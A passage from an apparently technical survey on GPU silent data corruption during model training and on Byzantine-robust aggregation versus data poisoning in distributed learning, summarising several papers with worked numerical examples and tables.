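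Lei and colleagues repeated a faulty matrix multiplication 920,000 times on one GPU. One number in the result should have been −8.58 × 10²⁰. The GPU occasionally returned a number close to zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity instead. When they trained a small language model on that GPU 50 times, only one run went visibly wrong.

### Simulated defects

In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how a defect inside a GPU changes its results. They simulated a cut-down data-centre GPU, including its individual logic gates, and fixed one signal at a time at 0 or 1 while running 63 short programs. About 25,000 of these tests silently produced wrong results, and another 28,000 caused a hang or an error signal.

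The silent cases contained about 600 million wrong numbers. Of these, 51% were zero, 48% were other valid numbers, and only 1% were infinity or "not a number". A program that checks only for those last two values would therefore miss nearly all of the wrong numbers, although it might still catch a fault that produces a few such values.

Fewer than 40% of the wrong but valid numbers had just one flipped bit, as in the example above, whereas Alibaba had reported 72–98% for its ordinary processors. Exponent bits flipped less often than fraction bits. The wrong numbers also appeared at regular intervals in memory, such as every fourth or sixteenth position, because a GPU's parallel calculations share some of its circuits.

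The figure for zeros may be too high. Many zeros came from faults that stopped a calculation from happening, and the simulated memory contained zeros to begin with. On a real GPU, the same fault might leave old data in place. The percentages also count wrong numbers rather than faults, so a single fault that wipes out half of a program's output has a large effect on them. But real defects show some of the same patterns. Lei and colleagues found a GPU whose errors came in groups of four at regular intervals, and the faulty multiplication described above sometimes gave results near zero.

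Altenbernd and colleagues tested which flipped bits affect training. They trained a 60-million-parameter model on one healthy GPU and flipped a chosen bit in the inputs to some of its matrix multiplications. Only flips in exponent bits measurably changed the loss. Tung and colleagues found that exponent bits flip least often, so most hardware errors of this kind probably do little harm.

The effect also depended on whether the error occurred in the forward or backward pass. Some errors in the forward pass made the loss jump, but it returned to normal at once. Errors in the backward pass could increase the gradient's length from about 2 to as much as 10¹⁹, or to infinity. The loss then rose and took time to recover.

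The frequency of faults mattered even more. The loss after 1,000 steps was 4.30 without faults and 7.38 with a harmful fault in every step. It was 4.77 with a fault in one step out of ten, 4.33 with one in a hundred, and 4.30 with one in a thousand. Training can evidently tolerate an occasional error if there are enough correct steps in between.

One type of error did permanent damage. Many training programs use an optimiser called Adam, which keeps a running average v of each parameter's squared gradient g and divides the parameter's step by √v. It updates the average by the formula

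new v = 0.999 × old v + 0.001 × g²

If g² is too large for the number format, v becomes infinite and stays infinite, because 0.999 times infinity is still infinity. Every later step for that parameter is then zero. Altenbernd and colleagues saw training stop completely in this way, but only when they turned off gradient clipping, the usual limit on the gradient's length.

In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger set of tests, focused on permanent defects. They simulated faults in the circuits of NVIDIA's H100 GPU and recorded over 6,000 patterns of wrong results. They then trained two small language models, with 124 million and 355 million parameters, on 16 healthy H100s and inserted these patterns into one GPU's computations. They did 7,664 of these training runs, each from scratch.

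Between 57% and 76% of the runs ended with a model as good as one trained without faults. The table shows results for the smaller model in three number formats. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently between exponent and fraction, while FP8 uses eight. "Worse" means perplexity differed from normal by more than 1%.

| Format | Unharmed | Worse | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
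| BF16 | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format because models from runs that didn't crash were almost unaffected. But FP8 runs also crashed most often. An operator might still prefer FP8, since a crash wastes time but can't go unnoticed.

Faults had no detectable effect on perplexity when they struck in up to 1% of steps, but they caused damage when they struck in 5% or more. Even with a fault in every step, the median FP16 model had a perplexity of 28.58, compared with 28.54 without faults, but the worst 5% of the models had a perplexity above 192.

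The harmful runs went wrong in several ways. In some, the loss jumped and recovered. In others, it jumped so often that training never recovered. In a third group, the loss ended above normal without warning. In a fourth, the loss looked normal while the parameters drifted from those of the fault-free model.

Models from the first and last of these groups also did slightly worse on language tests, even though their perplexity was close to normal. If the difference is real, the faults did lasting harm that doesn't show up in the loss. But small differences in test scores can arise by chance, as Ma and colleagues found when they changed the order of their data. The comparison would be more convincing if it included the spread of scores among fault-free models.

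The two sets of training simulations gave different results for errors in the forward pass. Altenbernd and colleagues found that these errors did little lasting harm, but Tyagi and colleagues found them among the most likely to crash training. The size of the faults may explain the difference. Altenbernd and colleagues corrupted the work of one small part of a GPU, while Tyagi and colleagues inserted faults that could corrupt whole patches of numbers.

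### How defective chips compare with attackers

Whether hardware faults match the worst-case model depends on the property being compared: the size of the errors, knowledge of other updates, coordination or persistence.

The worst-case model exaggerates the typical size of hardware errors but not their possible size, since a defective chip can produce errors as large as the number format allows. On Ma and colleagues' machines, the total error in the gradient never exceeded about a twentieth of the gradient's length.

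A chip's errors depend on the operation and the data, so they aren't random noise, and the same defect may keep producing the same kind of error. A broken chip might therefore push the model a little in the same direction at every step, as attacks that hide in normal variation do, even though it has no information about the other workers' updates.

A consistent error from one faulty worker would usually be too small to matter. Suppose one worker's gradient is always off by 5% of its length in the same direction. With 1,000 workers, averaging reduces this error to 0.005% of a step. After 10,000 steps of equal length, the errors add up to half a step. With only 16 workers, for example because each copy of a large model takes up 64 GPUs, they would add up to about 31 steps. The honest workers' gradients would also tend to correct the drift. An attacker whose errors were limited to the same size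 could do more harm by choosing their direction and recruiting accomplices.

Faulty GPUs are closer to the worst-case model in their persistence than stray bit flips would suggest. All the incidents that Lei and colleagues detected came from GPUs with permanent defects, which erred again seconds to days later. Their system could also have caught one-off errors but found none, although it checked only part of the work. This persistence helps defences that rely on a worker's history, and operators who prefer to find and remove the broken GPU.

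Nothing in these measurements suggests that separate defective chips coordinate. Two of them might err in the same round by chance, but on different numbers and by different amounts. This changes if their faults have the same cause.

### Faults with a common cause

A worst-case guarantee holds whatever f of the workers do, as long as the others work correctly. A software update can violate that condition by putting the same bug on every worker at once, whereas an attacker has to gain control of each additional worker. If a faulty mathematical routine doubles one entry of the gradient on all 1,000 workers, the median for that entry is also twice as large as it should be, and comparing the updates doesn't reveal the error because they all contain it.

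Chips can also fail together. Zheng and colleagues list design flaws among the causes of silent data corruption, and every chip of the same design would share such a flaw. Chips installed at the same time also age together, which matters if many defects appear after about a year. Since some faults depend on temperature, a cooling failure could cause errors in many weak chips at once.

There is much less evidence for such events than for single faults. The incidents in ByteDance's records mostly involved individual GPUs. The simulations don't add evidence, because Tyagi and colleagues assumed that only one GPU was defective at a time, and Altenbernd and colleagues used only one GPU. The clearest risk is still a software bug, which is unrelated to chip reliability.

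Exceeding f removes the guarantee, but it doesn't necessarily ruin the model. Suppose 1,000 workers should all send 1, and the server uses a trimmed mean that drops the 20 highest and 20 lowest values. If 60 workers share a defect that makes them send 0, the guarantee no longer holds, and 40 zeros remain among the 960 values the server averages. The result is 920/960, or about 0.96, so the step is only 4% too short. If 60 attackers sent −1,000 instead, the result would be about −41.

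A shared defect that flipped the first exponent bit would be far more dangerous, because 40 enormous values would survive the trimming. Norm bounding would still help, since it doesn't depend on f. With 6% of workers faulty, their combined contribution couldn't exceed 6% of the maximum length, whatever they sent.

Shared defects can also defeat checks that repeat a calculation on a second chip, because two chips with the same design flaw may give the same wrong answer. Comparing chips of different designs could reveal the flaw. Meta already trains tens of models on both AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, and *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* reports that the training loss differs by no more than 0.3% between them. Such a small difference makes a large flaw in either design unlikely, but Ma and colleagues' defective machines would have passed the same test for most of their training.

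## Do weaker faults allow better guarantees?

Many faults are milder than the worst case. A guarantee against Byzantine workers also covers data poisoning, but an operator who expects nothing worse than poisoned data might get a better model from a method designed only for that. Theorists who have compared the best possible guarantees disagree about whether such a method can do better.

### The damage that poisoned data can do

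Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, asked whether defending against Byzantine failure is "an overkill" when the only threat is data poisoning. They concluded that it isn't, for a large class of problems. They measured a model's error by how far the honest workers' average loss exceeds the lowest value it could have. When f of the n workers have poisoned data, they proved, no method of the usual kind can guarantee an error below the order of

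(f/n) × (ζ²/μ)

Here ζ² limits how much the honest workers' gradients differ, like G² in the earlier bounds. The constant μ comes from the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which requires the squared length of the gradient at every point to be at least 2μ times the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum. This rules out flat regions where training could get stuck above the minimum.

The proof uses two situations that the server can't tell apart. Suppose ten workers train a model with one parameter, θ. Each worker holds a number x and uses the loss ½(θ − x)², so its gradient is θ − x, and the best model for any group of workers is the mean of their numbers. Eight workers hold 0 and two hold 2. If the two workers with 2 are poisoned, the best model for the honest workers is 0. If two of the workers with 0 are poisoned instead, six honest workers hold 0 and two hold 2, so the best model for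 them is 0.5.

The server receives the same gradients in both situations. Its safest choice is 0.25, which gives an error of ½ × 0.25², or about 0.031, in either one. Every worker in this example sends the correct gradient for the number it holds, so an attacker doesn't need arbitrary updates to create this uncertainty about who is honest.

Farhadkhani and colleagues then showed that Byzantine workers can't cause error of a higher order. They analysed a known method in which workers send momentum and the server takes the trimmed mean. With f Byzantine workers, its final error is at most of the order (f/n)(ζ²/μ), provided that f/n stays below 1/2 by a fixed margin.

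The two limits grow at the same rate, but their values can be far apart. In the example, μ is 1 and we can set ζ² to 1. A trimmed mean that cuts two values from each end would return 0, so its error would be 0 or 0.125, depending on who is honest. The theorem guarantees only that the error won't exceed 12, which is nearly 400 times the unavoidable 0.031. Much of that gap may come from loose steps in the proof. Still, the theorem does not rule out that a method designed for poisoned data could do several times better.

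The same paper compares training speed. Sampling noise, with variance σ², slows training, and n honest workers reduce its effect by a factor of n. With f poisoned workers, the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the final error includes a term of at least the order

((1 + f)/n) × σ²/(με)

With 100 workers, ten poisoned ones can make this term 11 times as large. Poisoned workers are hard to detect because honest workers occasionally draw rare examples with extreme values, and the server needs many rounds to distinguish these from fabricated ones.

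The robust method is about as fast as this limit allows only if the loss has similar curvature in all directions. Otherwise its noise term is larger by a factor of L/μ, where L is an upper bound on the curvature. Farhadkhani and colleagues conjecture that no method can avoid this factor for the losses they consider.

### One bad hospital or a few errors everywhere

Accidental errors are often spread among all the workers, for instance because every hospital mislabels a few scans. Farhadkhani and colleagues extended their analysis to this case. If every worker has b bad examples out of m, and f workers have entirely bad data as well, the smallest error that any method can guarantee is of the order

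(f/n) × (ζ²/μ) + (b/m) × (σ²/μ)

The differences between workers, ζ², affect only the first term, and the differences between one worker's own examples, σ², affect only the second. Suppose 10% of all the scans have false labels. If all the mislabeled scans come from one hospital out of ten, the error depends on how much the hospitals differ, so a single unreliable hospital does more harm when hospitals treat very different patients. If every hospital instead mislabels a tenth of its scans, the error depends on how much the scans within a hospital differ.

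A method that trims twice achieves an error of this order. Each worker computes a trimmed mean over the gradients of its own examples, and the server computes another over the workers' results. This protects against scattered mistakes that the server cannot remove by rejecting whole workers.

These results cover only untargeted damage. Farhadkhani and colleagues left open whether they extend to backdoors.

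### Replacing a false gradient with false data

Two years earlier, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) had proved a more direct connection in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*. In certain systems, an attacker who can steer the shared model to a target by sending false gradients can also steer it arbitrarily close to that target with false data.

The theorem concerns personalised federated learning, in which users each have their own model as well as a shared one. Training minimises each user's loss on their own data plus a penalty for the distance between their model and the shared one. Users send the server only the gradient of that penalty. If the penalty is the squared distance, this gradient grows with the distance, so a user whose model is far from the shared one has a large influence on it.

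For example, suppose four users each have a model with one parameter, and three of them have so much data that their models stay at 1. The squared penalty puts the shared model at the average of the four. If the fourth user is an attacker who wants the shared model at −5, its personal model must be at −23, the same number that a model poisoner had to send under plain averaging. The attacker can generate examples and label them with the outputs of a model whose parameter is −23. With enough of these examples, its personal model settles near −23 and pulls the shared model close to −5, even though the attacker's software follows every instruction.

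The theorem requires convex losses and an attack whose false gradients converge to a fixed value. It also requires that any user with enough data can train the personal model they want, whatever the others do. Linear and logistic regression satisfy this last condition, but deep networks generally don't. Swapping two neurons changes a network's parameters without changing its behaviour, so a user has no single set of parameters to aim for. Farhadkhani and colleagues suggest that the theory still applies if users train only a network's last layer.

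They tested the attack on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Ten honest users had 6,000 images each, and the attacker wanted a model that labels every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2 and so on. About 2,000 false examples were enough for an effective attack. Instead of changing the labels on ordinary images, the researchers generated artificial images close to the boundaries between digits, where each label has the most influence.

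Penalizing the distance instead of its square stopped the version of the attack that sends false gradients. It limits each user's influence on the shared model, much as norm bounding limits the length of an update.

### When averaging beats robust rules

In both papers by Farhadkhani and colleagues, the attacker can invent its data freely. An attacker who can change only the labels has less power. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, give the example of an organisation's email system, where a hacker marks spam as "not spam" to corrupt the filter. They argue that robust rules are too conservative for such attacks and that plain averaging can work better.

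Their analysis assumes that no poisoned worker's gradient is ever further than a fixed distance A from the honest workers' mean gradient. Byzantine workers can violate this assumption, but label poisoners often can't. For softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to more than two classes, Peng and colleagues prove that a finite A exists if all inputs are non-negative, as pixel values are. With ten classes, A is at most about 6.3 times the length of the largest of the workers' average inputs.

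This limit makes plain averaging safe. If a share δ of the workers is poisoned, the average of all the gradients is

(1 − δ) × (honest mean) + δ × (poisoned mean)

It therefore differs from the honest mean by δ times the distance between the two means, or at most δA. Peng and colleagues prove that, after many rounds, the average squared length of the gradient during training is at most on the order of δ²A².

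For a robust rule, the corresponding limit is ρ²ξ², where ξ is the furthest that any honest worker's gradient can be from the honest mean. Like κ, ρ describes the quality of the rule, whose output must be within ρξ of the honest mean. No rule can have a ρ below the smaller of δ/(1 − 2δ) and 1. The two limits have the same hidden constants, so they can be compared directly. With 10% of workers poisoned, averaging's limit is 0.01A² and a robust rule's is at least 0.0156ξ². With 30% poisoned, averaging's limit is 0.09A² and a robust rule's is at least 0.56ξ².

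Which limit is lower depends on A and ξ. If the workers have similar data, ξ is small and a robust rule has the lower limit. If each worker holds examples of only one class, honest workers already differ about as much as false labels could make them differ, so A and ξ are similar and averaging has the lower limit.

Peng and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee less than the order of δ² times the smaller of A² and ξ². Averaging achieves this whenever A is no larger than ξ. According to the paper, the trimmed mean reaches the same order when few workers are poisoned, so the theory alone gives averaging only a modest advantage there. The difference becomes large as δ approaches one half, because the trimmed mean's limit then grows without bound.

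A robust rule can discard a useful gradient. Suppose each of ten workers holds images of a different digit, and a certain pixel is lit only in images of 3. At the start of training, the model gives each digit a probability of 0.1. The worker with the 3s sends a gradient of −0.9 for the weight that connects this pixel to the answer "3", and the other nine send 0. Averaging gives −0.09, so the model starts to associate the pixel with 3s. A trimmed mean that cuts one value from each end removes the −0.9 and returns 0, and the median is also 0, so the model can't learn from the only worker that has the relevant data.

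### The label-flipping experiments

Peng and colleagues compared averaging with several robust rules, using ten workers, one of which had false labels. The poisoned worker either changed each label b to 9 − b or replaced it with the label to which the current model gave the lowest probability. The table shows the results for both attacks. FABA and LFighter are defences that discard suspicious updates.

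| How the data were divided | Softmax regression on MNIST | Neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Averaging clearly worst | Nearly all methods close to the accuracy without an attack |
| Moderately unevenly | FABA and LFighter best | All did well on MNIST; averaging, FABA and LFighter best on CIFAR10 |
| One class per worker | Averaging best | Averaging best; the trimmed mean failed |

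When each worker had examples of only one class, even the best method did not reach the accuracy achieved without an attack. That was probably unavoidable, because no honest worker had examples of the poisoned worker's class.

In a further test on MNIST, Peng and colleagues varied how uneven the data was and what proportion of labels the poisoned worker flipped. When the data was most uneven, averaging did best at every proportion, including zero. Part of averaging's advantage therefore comes from using every honest worker's data rather than from resisting poison.

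### Performance on new data

A model can fit its training examples well and still do worse on new ones. Its generalisation error is the difference between its average loss on new data and on the training data. Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) avoided this issue by assuming that workers draw fresh examples in every round. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2026), Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues instead assumed that each worker has a fixed set of examples. They found that Byzantine failure can cause a larger generalisation error than data poisoning.

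They used uniform stability. The stability bound is the most that the model's loss on any input can change, averaged over the randomness in training, when one example held by one honest worker is changed and the model is retrained. A model that depends little on any single example can't owe much of its performance to memorising them, and the expected generalisation error never exceeds the stability bound.

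Boudou and colleagues studied SMEA, a rule that compares every group of n − f updates and averages the group whose largest variance in any direction is smallest. For convex losses, f poisoned workers can increase the stability bound by an amount proportional to f/(n − f). If at least a third of the workers are Byzantine, they can increase it by an amount of at least order √(f/(n − 2f)). The table compares these expressions for 30 workers.

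| Bad workers out of 30 | Data poisoning: f/(n − f) | Byzantine failure: √(f/(n − 2f)) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 0.67 | 1.41 | 2.1 |
| 14 | 0.88 | 2.65 | 3.0 |

Both expressions omit constants and factors for the step size, the number of rounds and the maximum gradient length. Including the constants from the proofs reduces the difference. With 12 bad workers, Byzantine failure can raise the bound by about 1.71 and data poisoning by at most 1.33.

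The proof for Byzantine failure shows how attackers can make a single example matter so much. Suppose 18 honest workers can send values between −1 and 1. Nine send 1 and nine send −1, so their mean is 0. The 12 Byzantine workers all send 2.06. The 18 values with the smallest variance are the 12 Byzantine values and six of the 1s, and SMEA returns their average, 1.71.

Meanwhile, the attackers watch one honest worker. If a single example in that worker's data is different, its update is slightly different too, and the attackers respond by sending an extremely large value. SMEA then discards the attackers' values and averages only the honest updates, which gives a result close to 0. A single example therefore determines whether the model moves 1.71 units per round or hardly moves at all.

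Poisoned workers can't carry out this attack, and in this example they couldn't send 2.06. They have to choose their data before training begins, so they can't react to what they see, and the loss function limits the size of their gradients.

Poisoned workers can still exploit how a robust rule chooses between groups of updates. Suppose three workers, one of them poisoned, send −1, 0 and 0.99. SMEA averages the closest pair, 0 and 0.99, and returns 0.495. The worker that sent 0 is honest and has 100 examples. If one example's contribution changes from 0 to −1, the worker's update becomes −0.01. The closest pair is then −1 and −0.01, and the result jumps to −0.505. A plain average would have changed by only 0.003. Boudou and colleagues don't know of a robust rule that avoids this problem.

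### How far the difference in generalisation extends

The difference between the two threats is proven only when at least a third of the workers are bad. Below that share, Boudou and colleagues have an upper limit for Byzantine failure but no matching lower limit. With three bad workers out of 30, the expressions are at most 0.33 for Byzantine failure and 0.11 for data poisoning, but the true difference might be much smaller. Few operators expect a third of their workers to be malicious, so the unresolved range below a third matters most in practice.

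The lower limit for Byzantine failure also applies specifically to SMEA, which is impractical for large systems. With 30 workers and f = 12, SMEA has to compare about 86 million groups. The upper limit for data poisoning covers any rule that averages n − f of the gradients, however the rule selects them. This includes Multi-Krum if it averages that many.

To show that the difference in stability affects performance on new data, Boudou and colleagues constructed a problem in which the generalisation error equals the change in loss from swapping one example, divided by 4(n − f). They simulated it with 15 workers, one example per worker and five training steps. Byzantine workers caused a larger error than the worst possible data poisoning for every number of bad workers from one to seven. The simulation uses the problem constructed for the proof, so it confirms the mathematics but doesn't show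 how large the difference would be for a realistic model.

### Reconciling the results

The four papers allow different kinds of bad data and measure different outcomes.

| Paper | What a poisoned worker can do | What the paper measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022 | Invent any data | Where the shared model ends up | False data can replace false gradients |
| Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024 | Invent any data | Loss when every round uses fresh examples | Errors of the same order |
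| Peng and colleagues | Send gradients within a distance A of the honest mean | Size of the remaining gradient on the training data | Averaging can beat robust rules |
| Boudou and colleagues | Choose data in advance, with a limit on the gradient's length | Difference between training data and new data | Byzantine failure is worse if f is at least n/3 |

The earlier example with ten workers shows why the results for averaging and for robust rules are compatible. Eight workers held 0 and two held 2, so averaging would return 0.4. Its error would be 0.08 if the workers with 2 were poisoned and 0.005 if they were honest. The trimmed mean's error could reach 0.125, so averaging has the smaller worst-case error. But if the two workers were poisoned and held 1,000 instead, averaging would return 200 and the trimmed mean would still return 0. Averaging is a good choice only when something limits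 the poisoned gradients. Without such a limit, as in Farhadkhani and colleagues' example, a data poisoner can produce almost any gradient and is nearly as powerful as a Byzantine worker.

The formulas also differ in how the error depends on the share of bad workers. It is proportional to f/n in Farhadkhani and colleagues' formula and to (f/n)² in Peng and colleagues', because the two describe heterogeneity differently. ζ² is an average over the honest workers, so a few of them can be very far from the rest, and attackers can pretend to be those few. ξ limits how far even the most unusual honest worker can be, which leaves a small group of attackers less room to deviate.

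The results on new data are also consistent with the results on training. Boudou and colleagues measure the difference between training data and new data, which Farhadkhani and colleagues remove by using fresh examples. We also can't tell from a larger generalisation error which threat is worse overall, because a program that ignored its data and always returned the same model would be perfectly stable but useless.

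An operator who can rule out every fault except false labels may therefore do better with averaging, provided that the workers' data differ greatly. If attackers can invent whole examples, designing for Byzantine failure does not increase the order of the training error. It may still weaken the guarantee for new data, which is one reason Boudou and colleagues recommend cryptographic proofs that workers have computed their updates correctly.

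### Errors that nobody chooses

None of these weaker models describes a hardware fault. Data poisoning doesn't cover a broken chip, because the chip's output doesn't have to be the correct gradient for any dataset. Peng and colleagues' assumption doesn't cover a flipped exponent bit, which can cause an error larger than any reasonable value of A. The Byzantine model covers both faults, but it also allows for knowledge and coordination that a chip doesn't have.

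*Learning Machines Implemented on Non-Deterministic Hardware* (2014) treats the errors of an imprecise accelerator as random noise that averages out to zero. The usual theory of training then applies with little change, because it already handles similar noise from computing gradients on random samples. But a defective chip may err consistently in one direction, so its errors wouldn't average out.

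*Fault Tolerance in Iterative-Convergent Machine Learning* (2018) treats hardware failures and memory corruption as disturbances to training, which then continues from the disturbed model. Suppose each correct step removes a tenth of the distance to the best model. A fault that makes the distance 100 times larger then adds about 44 steps, and one that makes it 10³³ times larger adds about 720. Even an enormous error is repairable in this simple case, because the number of extra steps grows only with the logarithm of the error's size. This guarantee doesn't extend to real neural networks, whose gradients may not lead back from a model so badly damaged.

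*MeCeFO* (2025) proves that its fault-tolerant method for training language models converges at the normal rate if faults change the combined gradient by a limited fraction. In the paper's experiments, the relative error stayed below 0.6. The defective machines that Ma and colleagues tested would easily meet the proof's condition, but a flipped exponent bit could violate it.

The closest theoretical match to hardware failures is "oblivious" noise. In *First Order Stochastic Optimization with Oblivious Noise*, Diakonikolas, Park and colleagues (2024) consider errors that may be arbitrarily large and may favour one direction, but don't depend on the current model or the sampled data. They assume only that each gradient has a probability greater than some value α of containing no such error.

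However, the limit of one half still applies without an attacker. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that if α is below one half, no method can guarantee finding a single solution close to the right one. Suppose a fault increases 60% of the gradients by 10. The server receives two groups of values, and the larger group is wrong, so the accidental fault misleads the server as effectively as an attack.

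Separate broken chips are unlikely to agree like this, and a theory could use that. Suppose ten workers process the same examples. Four send the correct value, 1, and six faulty ones send −900, −7, −2, 0, 0.3 and 12. The median is 0.65, but the only value that occurs more than once is 1, so the server can find the right answer even though most workers are wrong. The method would fail if five workers were stuck at 0, and in Tung and colleagues' simulations, zero was the most common wrong result. Oblivious noise also differs from real faults because a chip's errors often depend on the numbers it is processing.

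When few workers are faulty, norm bounding makes much of this theory unnecessary. If the limit M is high enough to leave honest updates unchanged, every faulty update will be within 2M of the honest mean after bounding. Peng and colleagues' calculation for averaging then applies with A = 2M, whether a broken chip or an attacker produced the error.

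## What protection costs when nobody misbehaves

A server that uses a robust aggregation rule applies it in every round, even when every worker is honest. In those rounds, the rule can make the model worse because it can't distinguish an unusual worker from a faulty one. Researchers call a protected system's accuracy with only honest workers its no-attack accuracy.

Suppose ten honest workers train a model with one parameter. Seven send the server 0 and three send 10, perhaps because those three are hospitals that treat a different kind of patient. The average is 3. A trimmed mean is lower, by an amount that depends on how many faulty workers the server prepares for.

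| Values dropped at each end | Values left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Seven 0s and three 10s | 3 |
| 1 | Six 0s and two 10s | 2.5 |
| 2 | Five 0s and one 10 | 1.67 |
| 3 | Four 0s | 0 |

The server drops only 10s from the top and only 0s from the bottom. When it prepares for three faulty workers, it drops every 10 but keeps some of the 0s, so the result is the same as if all ten hospitals had sent 0.

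A different rule with the same guarantee wouldn't help. Seven of the ten workers have exactly the same value, 0, so every (f, κ)-robust rule for three Byzantine workers must return 0.

### How the error grows with the tolerance

Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, turned this problem into a theorem. They point out that theorists had hardly studied what robust rules do when there are no Byzantine workers. Their analysis compares a rule's output with the mean of all n updates. If every worker is honest, the squared error can be as large as κ times the spread of the updates, and for any rule that tolerates f Byzantine workers,

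κ ≥ f / (n − f)

The ten-worker example reaches this limit exactly. With f = 3, the rule returns 0 instead of 3, so the squared error is 9. The spread is 21, so the ratio of squared error to spread is 9/21 = 3/7 = f/(n − f).

Chen, Zhang and Huang list Yang and colleagues' values for the main rules in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*. One of these rules is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. For 100 honest workers, the formulas give these values of κ:

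| Rule | Prepared for 1 | Prepared for 10 | Prepared for 30 | Prepared for 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0 (no protection) | 0 (no protection) | 0 (no protection) | 0 (no protection) |
| Trimmed mean | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Median | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Geometric median | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The trimmed mean meets the lower limit exactly, so no rule that tolerates the same number of faulty workers has a smaller worst-case error when everyone is honest. The median is a trimmed mean that drops as many values as possible. An operator who uses it accepts the error that comes with protection against 49 faulty workers, even if only one is likely to fail.

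These are worst cases, which occur when a few workers send values far from everyone else's. If five workers sent 0 and five sent 10, the trimmed mean and the median would both return 5, the correct average. But lopsided updates are common when workers hold different kinds of data, such as when only one worker has images of a particular digit.

Two earlier papers seem to show that protection need not harm learning when nobody misbehaves, but each result depends on a condition. Karimireddy and colleagues defined a robust rule in 2020 as one whose error is proportional to the share of Byzantine workers, so it returns the exact average when there are none. A rule can do this only if the server knows that nobody is misbehaving, in which case it could simply average the updates. Yin and colleagues wrote that a method with the best possible error rate doesn't sacrifice the quality of learning, but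 they assumed that all workers draw their data from the same source. Honest updates then differ only through sampling noise, which shrinks as each worker uses more data.

### Why more training doesn't remove the error

An error in one round can matter because later rounds may not correct it. The loss ½(θ − x)² from the data-poisoning example shows why when x = 0 for seven workers and x = 10 for three. Each worker's gradient is again θ − x, and the best shared model is θ = 3.

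A trimmed mean that drops three values from each end always removes the three hospitals' gradients and returns θ, the majority's gradient. Training therefore moves the model to θ = 0 and stops there, because the server computes a gradient of 0 even though the honest workers' mean gradient is −3.

Yang and colleagues prove that robust rules can leave this kind of error in gradient descent. They give lower bounds for general losses and for losses that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, and show that the bounds are tight. Chen, Zhang and Huang extend the result to workers that take several steps between rounds. In their version, there are always problems on which the model either never moves or satisfies, in the long run,

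(average squared length of the gradient) ≥ G² × f / (n − f)

when every worker is honest. As before, G² limits how much the workers' gradients differ. In the example G² is 21 and f is 3, so the bound is 9, the square of the remaining gradient. The bound on the loss is also exact here. The average loss is 15 at θ = 0 and 10.5 at θ = 3, and the formula predicts a gap of at least 4.5.

If all workers have the same data, G is zero and the bound disappears. A data centre, unlike a federated server, can come close to this by giving every worker a random sample from the same collection.

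### Guessing too low and guessing too high

Chen, Zhang and Huang show that guessing f too high raises the lower limit on κ. If b workers are actually Byzantine and the server prepares for f ≥ b, the limit is f/(n − b − f). They also prove that Krum with nearest neighbour mixing stays within a factor of 84 of this limit. These results establish how the error grows, but the factor is too large for them to give much information about its actual size.

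If f is smaller than b, the guarantee no longer holds, and training can diverge even when the losses satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality and would otherwise be easy to minimise.

To test this, they trained an image classifier on CIFAR10 with 16 workers and a trimmed mean. In some runs every worker was honest, and in others four workers sent random noise. They also varied how unevenly the ten kinds of image were divided among the workers. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the most and least uneven divisions.

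| Values dropped at each end | All honest, very uneven data | All honest, fairly even data | Four noisy workers, very uneven data | Four noisy workers, fairly even data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 53.0 | 79.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

When no workers were faulty, preparing for seven faulty ones lowered the model's accuracy by 2.4 percentage points if the data was divided fairly evenly among workers. With a very uneven division, accuracy fell by 22 points, or a third. With an intermediate division, not shown in the table, it fell by just under 4 points.

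Underestimating the number of noisy workers was much worse than overestimating it. Most runs that did so reached only about 10% accuracy, which is what random guessing among ten classes would give. Preparing for three noisy workers when there were four still held accuracy to 26% at best, apparently because one noisy value is left after trimming whenever all four fall on the same side. The noise is as likely to be positive as negative, so this happens for about one parameter in eight.

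With very uneven data and four values dropped from each end, the model surprisingly did better with four noisy workers (54.6%) than with none (48.5%). This is probably because the rule always drops eight values for each parameter. When four of those are noise, the rule keeps eight of the 12 honest values, compared with eight of 16 when there are no noisy workers.

The figures allow a rough calculation of when protection is worthwhile. Suppose an operator must choose between averaging all values and dropping the four highest and four lowest, and expects either no faults or four noisy workers. Protection gives higher expected accuracy if the chance of noisy workers is above about 3% when the data is fairly even, or above 28% when it is very uneven. An operator who would notice the failure and could restart without the bad workers might accept a higher risk before adding protection.

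Random noise is an easy test, since it resembles a hardware failure more than a carefully planned attack. An attack hidden in normal variation would probably damage the protected runs more, and the unprotected runs less, than the noise did here.

### Switching the protection off

Yang and colleagues also report experiments that support their theory. Based on these experiments, *ICML 2025 Accepted Papers* (2025), a summary from their own university, Nanjing University, recommends that the server use a robust rule for most of training, so that a fault doesn't force a restart, and then switch to averaging near the end if the cluster is healthy. In the example with three hospitals, the model would settle at 0 under the robust rule and move to 3 after the switch.

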